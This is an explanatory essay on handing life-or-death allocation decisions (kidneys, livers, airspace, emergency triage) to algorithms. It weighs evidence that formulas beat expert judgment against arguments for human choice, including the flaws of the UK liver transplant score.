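# Letting algorithms allocate organs, airspace and emergency care: fewer errors against public distrust

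## What is handed to an algorithm when lives are at stake

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning information into an output. Algorithms do work that would otherwise fall to human judgment in several kinds of decisions on which lives depend. In the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive each donated kidney. Airliners carry equipment that detects possible collisions and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Some emergency departments use software to estimate which new arrivals are sickest.

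The authority given to an algorithm varies widely. It may provide decision support, advising a person who then decides, or the decision may be delegated to it, so that its output is final or stands unless a person intervenes. Many of these decisions also determine who gets something scarce, such as an organ, a bed, a clinician's time or a landing slot. Any argument about delegating them involves comparing the algorithm with people choosing unaided, and one of the best-documented cases of unaided choice comes from Seattle in the early 1960s.

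### The Seattle committee

Until 1960 permanent kidney failure was always fatal. Dialysis machines, which clean the blood outside the body, existed, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could use them only on patients whose kidneys would soon recover. Belding Scribner of the University of Washington solved this problem with a U-shaped tube that stayed in the patient's arm. Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*, a legal history of dialysis, describes the center that opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. Far more people needed treatment, and the center's founders thought that physicians alone should not choose among them. The county medical society therefore appointed seven unpaid, anonymous residents: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon.

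Alexander (1962), a journalist who wrote about the group for *Life* magazine, listed what its members had agreed to weigh, including age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation. She used the members' memories to reconstruct a meeting with five candidates for two places. The housewife pointed out that a chemist and an accountant were well educated. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labor leader considered how likely each man's widow was to remarry. The group chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

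The committee did much of its excluding with crude rules, though, rather than case-by-case judgment. On medical advice, it first ruled out everyone over 45 and all children. It then ruled out anyone from outside Washington state, on the grounds that the state's taxpayers had funded the research. Alexander reported that these rules improved each remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four. Most people with failing kidneys never reached the committee's discussion. Christopher Blagg, who later directed the center, estimated in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee saw 80 medically suitable cases from 1962 to 1967 and turned down 20.

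The committee's discussion drew the criticism. Alexander remarked that a sensible candidate would father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others did. In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained of a "middle-class suburban value system" with no room for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They could not say which of several other methods was best, but thought any of them better than ad hoc comparisons of social worth. This is an argument for a rule or a lottery, and it doesn't depend on computers. The committee itself had discussed drawing straws at its first meeting. It is also unclear whether doctors choosing alone would have done better. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that Shaldon, an early dialysis doctor in London, thought the best patients had a stable marriage,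 their own home, private transport and sufficient income.

The committee's work ended because funding grew. By 1971, according to Sanford, there was enough money to treat every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred, and in October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended federal insurance to most people with permanent kidney failure. Money can buy more dialysis machines, but there are still too few kidneys for transplant, so the problem of choosing who receives one remains.

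### Four things called "the algorithm"

Someone who complains that "the algorithm" passed over a patient may mean a prediction, a rule that uses facts about patients to set their priority, a recommendation, or a decision that takes effect unless somebody overrides it.

The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score is a percentage that compares adult kidney candidates by how long they are predicted to live after a transplant, and a lower score means longer predicted survival. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, gives the full formula in *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025). The formula uses age, years on dialysis, diabetes, and any earlier organ transplant. In one of the guide's examples, a 52-year-old has no diabetes and has never had a transplant or started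 dialysis. Each year of age over 25 adds 0.047, which comes to 1.31, and not being on dialysis adds 0.13, for a total of 1.44. A table built from everyone on the waiting list at the end of 2023 converts 1.44 into a score of 18%, which means that roughly 18% of candidates have a longer expected survival.

A separate rule sets priority for kidneys, using both the EPTS and a score for the organ, the Kidney Donor Profile Index or KDPI (again, lower means longer-lasting). Candidates with an EPTS of 20% or less go ahead of other adults in the same distance band for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less. For the remaining four-fifths of kidneys, the EPTS isn't used, and waiting time, tissue matching and other factors determine the order. People chose that cutoff and decided to reward longevity. The same prediction could be used to give priority to those with the least time left instead.

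OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets out a 100-point scale on which survival while waiting and survival after transplant carry 23.6111 points each, and joining the list before the age of 18 carries 18.8889. How much a patient's youth ought to count is a value judgment, though the four decimal places make it look like a measurement.

A recommendation leaves the choice with a person. For example, a triage program might display "urgent" but let the nurse enter something else. Nurses may never do so, however, and on a busy night the recommendation can become the default without anyone deciding that it should.

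The match run, the ranked list of compatible candidates that the US transplant system generates for each donated organ, is closer to a decision. Organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from people who have died, must follow the list's order unless an approved variance applies, according to the Alliance, a US organ donation group. A hospital that receives an offer can decline it, and OPTN's *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limits* (2023) gives it one hour to do so or to provisionally accept.

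Many arguments go wrong by confusing these meanings. Showing that the EPTS predicts well or poorly does not show whether longevity is a good basis for priority. In a panel discussion transcribed by Hendrix (2023), in *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson, who wrote a book about the kidney rules, worried about a related confusion. He called quantification "a moral anesthetic" because it makes a cruel choice look like a math problem, in which Alice gets the organ because she has more points than Bob. He acknowledged that anesthetics also have their uses.

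None of this requires machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings to fit many past cases, often in a form that nobody can easily read. Statisticians derived the EPTS from the survival of past recipients, but the formula is one line of arithmetic that a patient can check on a scientific calculator. The kidney committee asked for only four factors to keep it simple and transparent. Most triage scales are printed charts or sets of questions, and the collision avoidance equipment on most airliners follows published logic that engineers wrote in advance. Machine-learned models arrived more recently, mainly in emergency departments. The objection that nobody can explain the output therefore has some force against those models but hardly any against the EPTS.

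### What is scarce, who decides, and how fast

Kidneys for transplant are scarce. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit contractor to the transplant system, reports in *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) that 27,573 kidney transplants took place in 2025, 21,052 of them with kidneys from deceased donors, while more than 90,000 people were still waiting. A procurement organization enters the donor's details, and the computer produces the match run. The transplant team must then accept quickly, or the offer moves to the hospital with the next candidate, as ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) explains. All this must happen within 24 to 36 hours, which is how long a kidney keeps outside the body, according to Quartz. A wrong decision might leave a usable kidney untransplanted, give a long-lasting kidney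 to a patient with few years to live, or skip a candidate without good reason. Some of these errors are hard to detect, because nobody can observe how the other candidate would have done with the organ.

In air traffic control, runway time and airspace are scarce. Controllers allocate both, mostly by radio, and keep aircraft apart by set minimum distances, commonly three or five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically where they have radar. Planners can rearrange arrivals hours ahead, but a controller who notices two aircraft converging usually has minutes. If the controller misses it, the aircraft's own collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold, with perhaps half a minute to spare. The pilots have to respond within seconds. A wrong decision puts two aircraft too close together, and radar usually records this even when nobody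 is hurt.

Emergency departments run short of beds and clinicians' time. Triage, which means sorting patients by urgency to decide who gets treatment first, generally falls to a nurse. The nurse has a few minutes to judge each case from the patient's account of the symptoms and some vital signs, using a scale that commonly has five levels. The sickest go straight in, while the least urgent may wait for hours. The mistake everyone fears is taking a heart attack for indigestion and sending the patient to the waiting room. A panel of seven citizens could not work this fast. *What if some patients are more “important” than others*, an ethics paper prompted by Covid-19, makes the same point about ventilators, which doctors may have to assign within hours or, in rare cases, a few minutes.

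### Someone must lose, someone must wait, or someone must err

The three fields also differ in where the harm comes from, and this matters more than the difference in speed.

Even if predictions were perfect and the ranking were always followed, most of those 90,000 people would still go without a kidney transplant this year, and some would die. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 3,743 candidates who left the waiting list in 2024 because they had died and 4,901 more who had become too sick for the operation. Reducing errors would help a little, because 29.3% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered for transplant that year went unused, and presumably some of those would have helped someone. But reducing errors cannot determine who should go without a transplant.

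When nobody makes an error in air traffic control, every aircraft lands safely, though some land late. Choosing which aircraft to delay is also a form of allocation, and airlines care about it, but it doesn't decide who is harmed. An air traffic control algorithm can therefore be judged almost entirely by how many errors it makes.

In triage someone must wait. On a quiet night, waiting does little damage if patients are seen in the right order, and triage resembles air traffic control. In a crowded department, even patients whom the nurse has ranked correctly may get worse in the queue. In a disaster with more patients than ventilators, triage resembles kidney allocation, because some patients must go without.

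An algorithm's good record in one field does little to justify using algorithms in another. If automatic warnings prevent midair collisions, that is a reason to trust those warnings, but only a weak reason to let a formula decide who gets a kidney.

### Misses, false alarms and the c-statistic

Any system that sorts dangerous cases from safe ones can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm over a safe one. Emergency clinicians call the first error undertriage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) and the second overtriage (rating a patient as more urgent than they are).

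If 10 of 100 arriving patients are in real danger and a tool flags 20 people, including 8 of those 10, it misses 2 and raises 12 false alarms. With a lower threshold that flags 40 people, it might catch 9 and miss 1, but with 31 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does. Undertriage mostly hurts the patient whom the nurse has misjudged, while overtriage hurts other people by filling beds and taking up staff, so it is easier to overlook. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones, in cockpits as much as in hospitals.

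Researchers often summarize a model's performance with the c-statistic, also called the AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Suppose a model estimates five patients' risk of collapse. It gives 90% and 40% to the two who later collapse, and 60%, 30% and 10% to the three who stay well. Pairing each patient who collapses with each who stays well makes six pairs. The model ranks five pairs correctly and one incorrectly (40% against 60%), so its c-statistic is 5/6, or about 0.83.

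A tool can have a high c-statistic and still miss everyone it was meant to find. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83. But an alarm set at 50% catches one of the two collapses with the original scores and neither with the halved ones.

OPTN estimates a c-statistic of 0.69 for the EPTS, which means that for two recipients, the score correctly predicts which one will die sooner about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72, so the committee lost little accuracy by choosing a short formula. OPTN acknowledges that the score separates patients at opposite ends of the range better than it separates similar ones, and gives this as a reason for sorting candidates into two broad groups instead of ranking them individually. That is sensible, but a candidate at 21% still stands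 behind one at 20% for the best kidneys, even though their prospects are practically the same.

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some think algorithms should make more of these decisions because they make fewer errors than people. Others think a person should decide, whatever advice a machine provides. Still others would allow delegation only under rules the public has helped make.

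## The case for delegating: fewer and more consistent errors

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a kidney transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would receive a kidney from a donor killed in a car crash. He was groggy, had only a few minutes and no time to review charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Most kidneys are not allocated this way, since in the United States the match run would normally have ranked those patients already, but the case shows how badly placed a person can be to choose a recipient.

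The two philosophers trace bad moral judgments to ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias, which includes favoring friends as well as racial prejudice. People already criticize each other for these failings, so judging the surgeon by them doesn't impose an outside standard. A hospital ethics committee is only a partial remedy, because its members rarely have time to read everything, they meet briefly, and some listen only to certain colleagues.

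Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, though, want decision support rather than delegation. They propose a program that learns from a surgeon's answers to hundreds of invented cases and predicts what he would say if he were well informed and unbiased. If the prediction differs from his choice, he has a reason to reconsider, but he still decides. Justifying delegation requires evidence that an algorithm chooses better than people do, not just that people choose badly. Psychologists have been collecting such evidence since the 1950s.

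### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction from facts such as test scores or symptoms. In clinical prediction an expert judges the facts, and in statistical or mechanical prediction a formula combines them. Meehl concluded from the studies then available that statistical prediction is generally more accurate.

Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always equaled or outperformed clinicians. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians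 did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither had a clear lead. Even when a formula is no more accurate than an expert, it is usually cheaper and gives the same answer whenever it is given the same case.

Even a very crude formula can predict better than human judges. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at how a psychology department chose its graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings professors later gave the students (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A formula with statistically fitted weights for an entrance test, college grades and the college's selectivity reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. Fitted weights partly reflect chance when the sample is small, and equal weights avoid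 that problem. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the other four studies Dawes tabulated.

His explanation was that experts know which facts matter but are bad at adding them up. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did. Kuncel (2013) described the same pattern in later reviews, where people collected information well but combined it less well.

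Dawes's claim covers cases where the expert and the formula have the same facts, and a doctor at the bedside often knows something the formula doesn't. But Dawes, who wrote that refusing the better method "is cheating the people we serve", was wary of letting experts make exceptions on that basis. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent must reject a higher-scoring one, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, a patient who moves up the kidney list for a good reason pushes down others whose reasons nobody asked about.

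### Who gets a test for a heart attack

Emergency doctors have facts that a formula lacks, which makes their decisions a harder test of the argument. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to see whether doctors were testing the right people for blocked coronary arteries. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first. Doctors ordered one or the other in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients tested later received a stent or bypass surgery.

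Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts about each patient, all available on arrival. They then checked it on patients excluded from the training data. Among those doctors had tested, about 1% of the lowest-risk tenth needed treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value.

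Doctors also missed patients, testing only 38.3% of even the highest-risk group. That proves little on its own, because they might have had good reasons not to test the others. But among untested patients in the top two risk groups, 8.26% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, and clinical guidelines call for considering a test at 2%. Some of these patients hadn't even had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors order at the slightest suspicion.

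The study also compared patients across shifts. Doctors tested more patients on some shifts than on others, possibly because of who was working at the triage desk, and patients mostly don't choose their shift. On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But the highest-risk patients were about a third less likely to die within a year if they came on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest, a drop of roughly 2.5 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on the model's risk estimates for untested patients.

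The doctors seem to have used too simple a picture of risk. A model with 49 variables best matched their choices, but predicting the test results best took 224. They also gave too much weight to chest pain. Telling them to test less wouldn't help, because on shifts with less testing, high-risk patients are tested less too. In a simulation of better choices, the number of tests falls by 47%, and 29% of the worthwhile tests go to patients whom doctors currently don't test. The researchers would give doctors the predictions to combine with what they already know.

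Randomized trials also provide some evidence, at least for narrow tasks. Tradeoffs, a health policy news outlet, describes one that compared first readings of heart scans by an AI tool and by sonographers. The sonographers' readings were more than twice as likely as the AI's to need a correction large enough to affect treatment, though all 3,495 scans came from one health system.

### Noise

A person's errors are also inconsistent. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgment to target shooting. A team is biased if its shots cluster to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter. Noise here means unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says he became interested in noise after seeing how much insurance underwriters differed over identical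 cases, and how little people knew about these differences. He suspects that noise is often a bigger source of error than bias.

The two combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term in the squared errors also averages to zero, and the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared.

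Suppose a patient's true risk of collapse is 30%. One nurse puts it at 45% and another at 25%, so their errors are +15 and −5 points. The bias is the average error, 5, and each nurse is 10 points away from that average, so the noise is 10. The mean squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. A rule that always puts the risk at 37% has a bias of 7 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 49, much lower than the nurses' despite its larger bias. A patient seen by the second nurse would get a more accurate estimate than the rule's, but nobody can know in advance which nurse will be closer.

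Dawes also reported that formulas psychologists had built to imitate individual judges generally predicted better than the judges themselves, probably because the formulas were consistent. Formulas with random weights did about as well, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. The advantage may therefore have come less from capturing the judges' wisdom than from applying it the same way each time.

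But people can also reduce noise without an algorithm. The two nurses' estimates average 35%, which is only 5 points off and closer than the rule's estimate. Noise is therefore as much a reason to get second opinions as to delegate, except when there is no time for one, such as when a donated kidney must be allocated quickly at 3 a.m. Squared error also treats estimates 10 points too low and 10 points too high as equally bad, although in triage the low one is usually more dangerous.

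### Outcomes that nobody observes

An algorithm has to learn from past cases, and hospitals know the results of tests and treatments only for the people who had them. If doctors chose those people for reasons they didn't record, the algorithm may be wrong about everyone else.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found this problem in their own model. In the patients they had set aside, doctors' tests had found 266 blockages. By the model's estimates, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would find 2,738 more, which the researchers considered implausible. When they added ECG readings, which the doctors had seen but the model hadn't used, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients. They therefore relied on what later happened to the untested patients rather than on the model's estimates.

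A follow-up study shows how badly models can fail without such a check. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict from ECGs which catheterized patients would get a stent or bypass. Among these patients, the models had respectable c-statistics of 0.740 to 0.770. They then tested the models on 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. At predicting who would have a major heart problem or die within 30 days, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing (0.5). They tended to rank patients who had these outcomes below patients who did not.

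A made-up example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 20 have a blockage that an ECG can't detect. Doctors notice alarming symptoms in 36 of the 1,000, including 18 of those 20. They test all 36 and find a blockage in half. If tests on patients with abnormal ECGs find a blockage only 30% of the time, a model trained on the test results and given only ECGs will predict a higher risk for patients with normal ones. Yet only 2 of the 964 untested patients have a blockage.

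Defenders can reply that careful design fixes this. When Schubert and colleagues trained models on types of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG, the c-statistics among untested patients rose to between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had a c-statistic of only 0.310. Defenders can also say that people learn from the same lopsided evidence. Dawes describes a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table, neglects it, and then gets a poor tip.

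Both replies seem right, but they depend on following up the patients who weren't tested. A hospital that checked one of the faulty models only on catheterized patients would have seen a good score and no sign of the fault. For kidneys, even follow-up can't show how a candidate who was passed over would have done with the organ.

### Predicting the wrong thing

An algorithm can also be accurate at something that isn't quite what matters. Hoodline's *Boston’s New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026) reports a test in which an OpenAI model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about 67% of emergency patients at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, an emergency doctor objects that a doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, not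 to guess the final diagnosis. Doctors deliberately consider heart attacks before heartburn in patients with chest pain, even though heartburn is more common, so they will lose marks on a test that rewards the most likely answer.

Better decisions may not lead to better health. In a randomized trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, some clinicians had an AI adviser that suggested diagnoses and treatments. Experts who didn't know which clinicians had used the adviser rated those clinicians' treatment plans higher. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the adviser and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, serious outcomes are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest benefit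 could take more than 100,000 patients. The clinicians were free to ignore the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about delegation.

Defenders reply that a better target can be chosen, and that anyone can at least inspect a model's target. Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, tells an audience to ask which variable an AI is predicting, since "heart attack" in the data might mean a blood test result or a pattern on an ECG. It is much harder to find out what a tired doctor is aiming at. Dawes had also heard the objection, from people who thought experts would predict better than models if the outcome were more important or further off. He replied that they had failed to produce an example in 25 years. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts experts' forecasts, but it doesn't help a hospital that has picked the wrong thing to forecast.

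### The same error for everyone

In the nurses example, the rule's errors are all in the same direction. A rule that underrates a group of patients does so in every hospital that uses it. Critics say this happened to younger patients under the UK's liver transplant score. When doctors decide instead, a patient whom one doctor underrates may see another who doesn't.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in people, though they expect some to remain. An auditor can compare how often a Black patient and an otherwise similar white patient would get the kidney, and adjust the program. Leaving patients' race out of the program's data isn't enough, because postal codes and other facts carry much of the same information, and the auditor needs to know race to find the bias at all.

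Doctors also share errors, so their mistakes don't fully cancel out. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of their analysis on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the country, they again found too many tests for low-risk patients and too few for high-risk ones. The choice is often between an error that many doctors share and one in a program, which is easier to find and fix. But someone has to look for the program's error, and until they do, the program will repeat it in every case.

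### What better prediction leaves open

Dawes also describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers named three goals: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. The researchers asked the ballistics experts only how well each bullet met those goals. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should matter, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

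The equal weights caused little trouble because the new bullet was better in every respect. In kidney allocation, one option is seldom better in every respect. A rule that favors longer survival passes over people who have waited longer, and better forecasts don't settle whether it should. The error formula doesn't settle this either, because it measures how far a judgment is from the true answer. We eventually learn how long a patient survived, but no later event reveals who ought to have had the kidney. If five surgeons would give the same kidney to five different patients, a rule can at least make the choice consistent, though it may still be unfair.

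Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask the public which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney. Most people in their early surveys agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should count and that race and wealth shouldn't. Respondents disagreed about whether to count a criminal record or a patient's dependents, which the Seattle committee did consider. Two people can disagree about these factors even if they accept the same forecast of how long each candidate will live.

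## The case for leaving the decision to people

Some people would leave these decisions to people even if formulas forecast better. A few of their reasons depend on formulas making mistakes, but others would apply even to a formula that made none.

### Judgment and mercy

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He thought people acquire judgment by living a human life, which a machine doesn't do. Applied to organs or hospital beds, the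 argument is that a person choosing between two dying patients understands what death means to them, and can set a rule aside when following it would be cruel.

Part of the argument is that computers can't do certain things, and this has become weaker as programs have improved. The rest is about what they shouldn't do however capable they become, which needs a separate reason. Weizenbaum's was that some work consists partly of one person's respect and understanding for another, which a machine would leave out even if it reached the same result. That is plausible for therapy but less so for transplants, since whoever ranks the candidates may never meet them.

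Mercy is also harder to defend when helping one person means denying another. A judge who shortens a sentence takes nothing from the next defendant, but a surgeon who gives a kidney to one patient out of mercy takes it from another, who may need mercy just as much. Mercy has no role in collision avoidance, and in triage it usually does less harm. A nurse who lets a frightened child go first, for example, makes a few people wait longer.

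### A decision-maker who can listen

Another argument is that people whose lives are at stake are morally entitled, whatever the law provides, to put their case to someone who could be persuaded by it. A formula uses only the facts its designers chose, so nothing else a patient says can change the result. On this view, a hearing shows respect even to the patient who loses, in a way that a formula reaching the same decision does not.

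Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, give a related reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant and a surgeon could need a liver, but a program will never be in either position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect machines to outperform people eventually, so their argument doesn't depend on machines making errors.

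But human decision-makers often don't listen either. The Seattle committee's members were anonymous, so a rejected candidate couldn't ask them why. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the UK allocated livers to transplant centers by geographic zone before 2018. Each center then chose a recipient according to its estimate of need, without necessarily hearing from the patients.

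Hearings also help people who can argue their case well, or whose doctors can. In the United States, a national board meant to correct the scoring formula considers requests from hospitals whose patients are sicker than their scores suggest, according to UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. Its decisions can be noisy too. UNOS (2025) records a complaint that a patient registered at two hospitals can receive a different exception score at each. The person who complained wanted the score to depend on the patient's risk, not on the hospital or on which reviewers saw the request.

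There is no time for a hearing once a liver has been donated, but a patient could have one months earlier, when joining the waiting list. British doctors can already ask a national panel to admit someone who doesn't meet the criteria for a liver transplant. But patients already on the list had no way to appeal against their place on it, and this became part of a public dispute.

### The UK liver score

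Since March 2018 a formula has ranked most adults on the UK's liver waiting list. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the health service body that runs organ donation, traces the formula to a 2014 recommendation to rank patients by how much a transplant would benefit them. Planners had compared several ways of offering livers, looking for the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it.

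The ranking applies to livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria, after patients in more urgent groups have had their chance. For each adult whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's, the computer works through these steps:

1. It predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, using facts such as age, diagnosis and blood tests.
2. It predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver, taking into account facts about the donor too.
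3. It subtracts the first figure from the second to get the Transplant Benefit Score.
4. It puts the patient with the highest score first. The transplant center has 45 minutes to accept or decline the liver before the offer moves on.

This sounds as if it should favor the young, who have more years to gain. But both predictions stop at five years, so the calculation is really:

score = expected years alive in the next five with the transplant − expected years alive in the next five without it

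Suppose a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old both need the same liver, and we know exactly how long each would live.

| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 2 | 30 | 28 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 62-year-old | 1 | 12 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The 30-year-old would gain 17 more years than the 62-year-old, but the 62-year-old gets the liver. Raising the limit to ten years gives the 30-year-old a score of 8 and the 62-year-old a score of 9, so the order stays the same. The 30-year-old comes first only if the limit is more than 13 years. Real forecasts are averages that allow for some patients dying early, so raising the limit would start to help younger patients before it reached 13 years.

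The limit gives nearly everyone the same credit for having a transplant. This doesn't by itself favor older patients, but the ranking then depends on who would die soonest without a transplant. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues put expected survival with a transplant at about four and a half years for most groups. They note the irony that survival after transplant was supposed to be the main reason for adopting the new score.

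A 2024 modeling study by Attia and colleagues shows the effect in two age groups of Scottish patients with about equally severe disease. With a transplant, the median survival the score predicted was 1,599 days for patients aged 60 or over and 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without one, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The median benefit was almost twice as large for the older group.

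A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in an official consultation in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but a different flaw was the first to prompt a revision. Narayanan and colleagues recount that the score predicted patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme. The flaw probably arose because the developers had fitted separate models to two different sets of patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* dates the revised estimates to October 2022.

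The age problem reached the public in November 2023 through a *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarize. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score, and saw how the score treated age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. Attia and colleagues found a less absolute pattern. Many younger patients needed very severe disease to get an offer, while some older patients could get one without being sick enough to qualify for the list.

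The developers had justified the limit by saying that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer records were not. Defenders of the score also argued that it had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the old system, though they suspect the move to a national list may explain some of the improvement. The official monitoring figures are less clear. Under the new scheme, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Those figures include the pandemic and aren't adjusted for changes in who was waiting.

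The health service responded more fully by reviewing the whole scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations responded by asking the health service to publish the calculation clearly, reconsider how much weight it gives to age, and count quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. By September 2025, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review was recommending a score based on need, an end to using age without adjustment, an appeals process, and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe had co-written the 2024 study criticizing the score. The allocation policy that took effect in October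 2025 still used the old score, which included age.

People who favor delegation can fairly say that a formula's failures should be visible, as this one was. A patient with a web browser could change one number and see the effect, whereas nobody can rerun a surgeon's past decisions with only the patient's age changed. But a flaw can remain long after it is found. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the liver rankings, and staff removed it after eight days. But the five-year limit, which the planners had chosen deliberately, was still in place ten years after patients objected to it. PSC Support also complained that other agreed changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

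Protest can eventually change how organs are allocated. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant is about to give children much higher priority for adult donor hearts, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults.

### The case the formula misses

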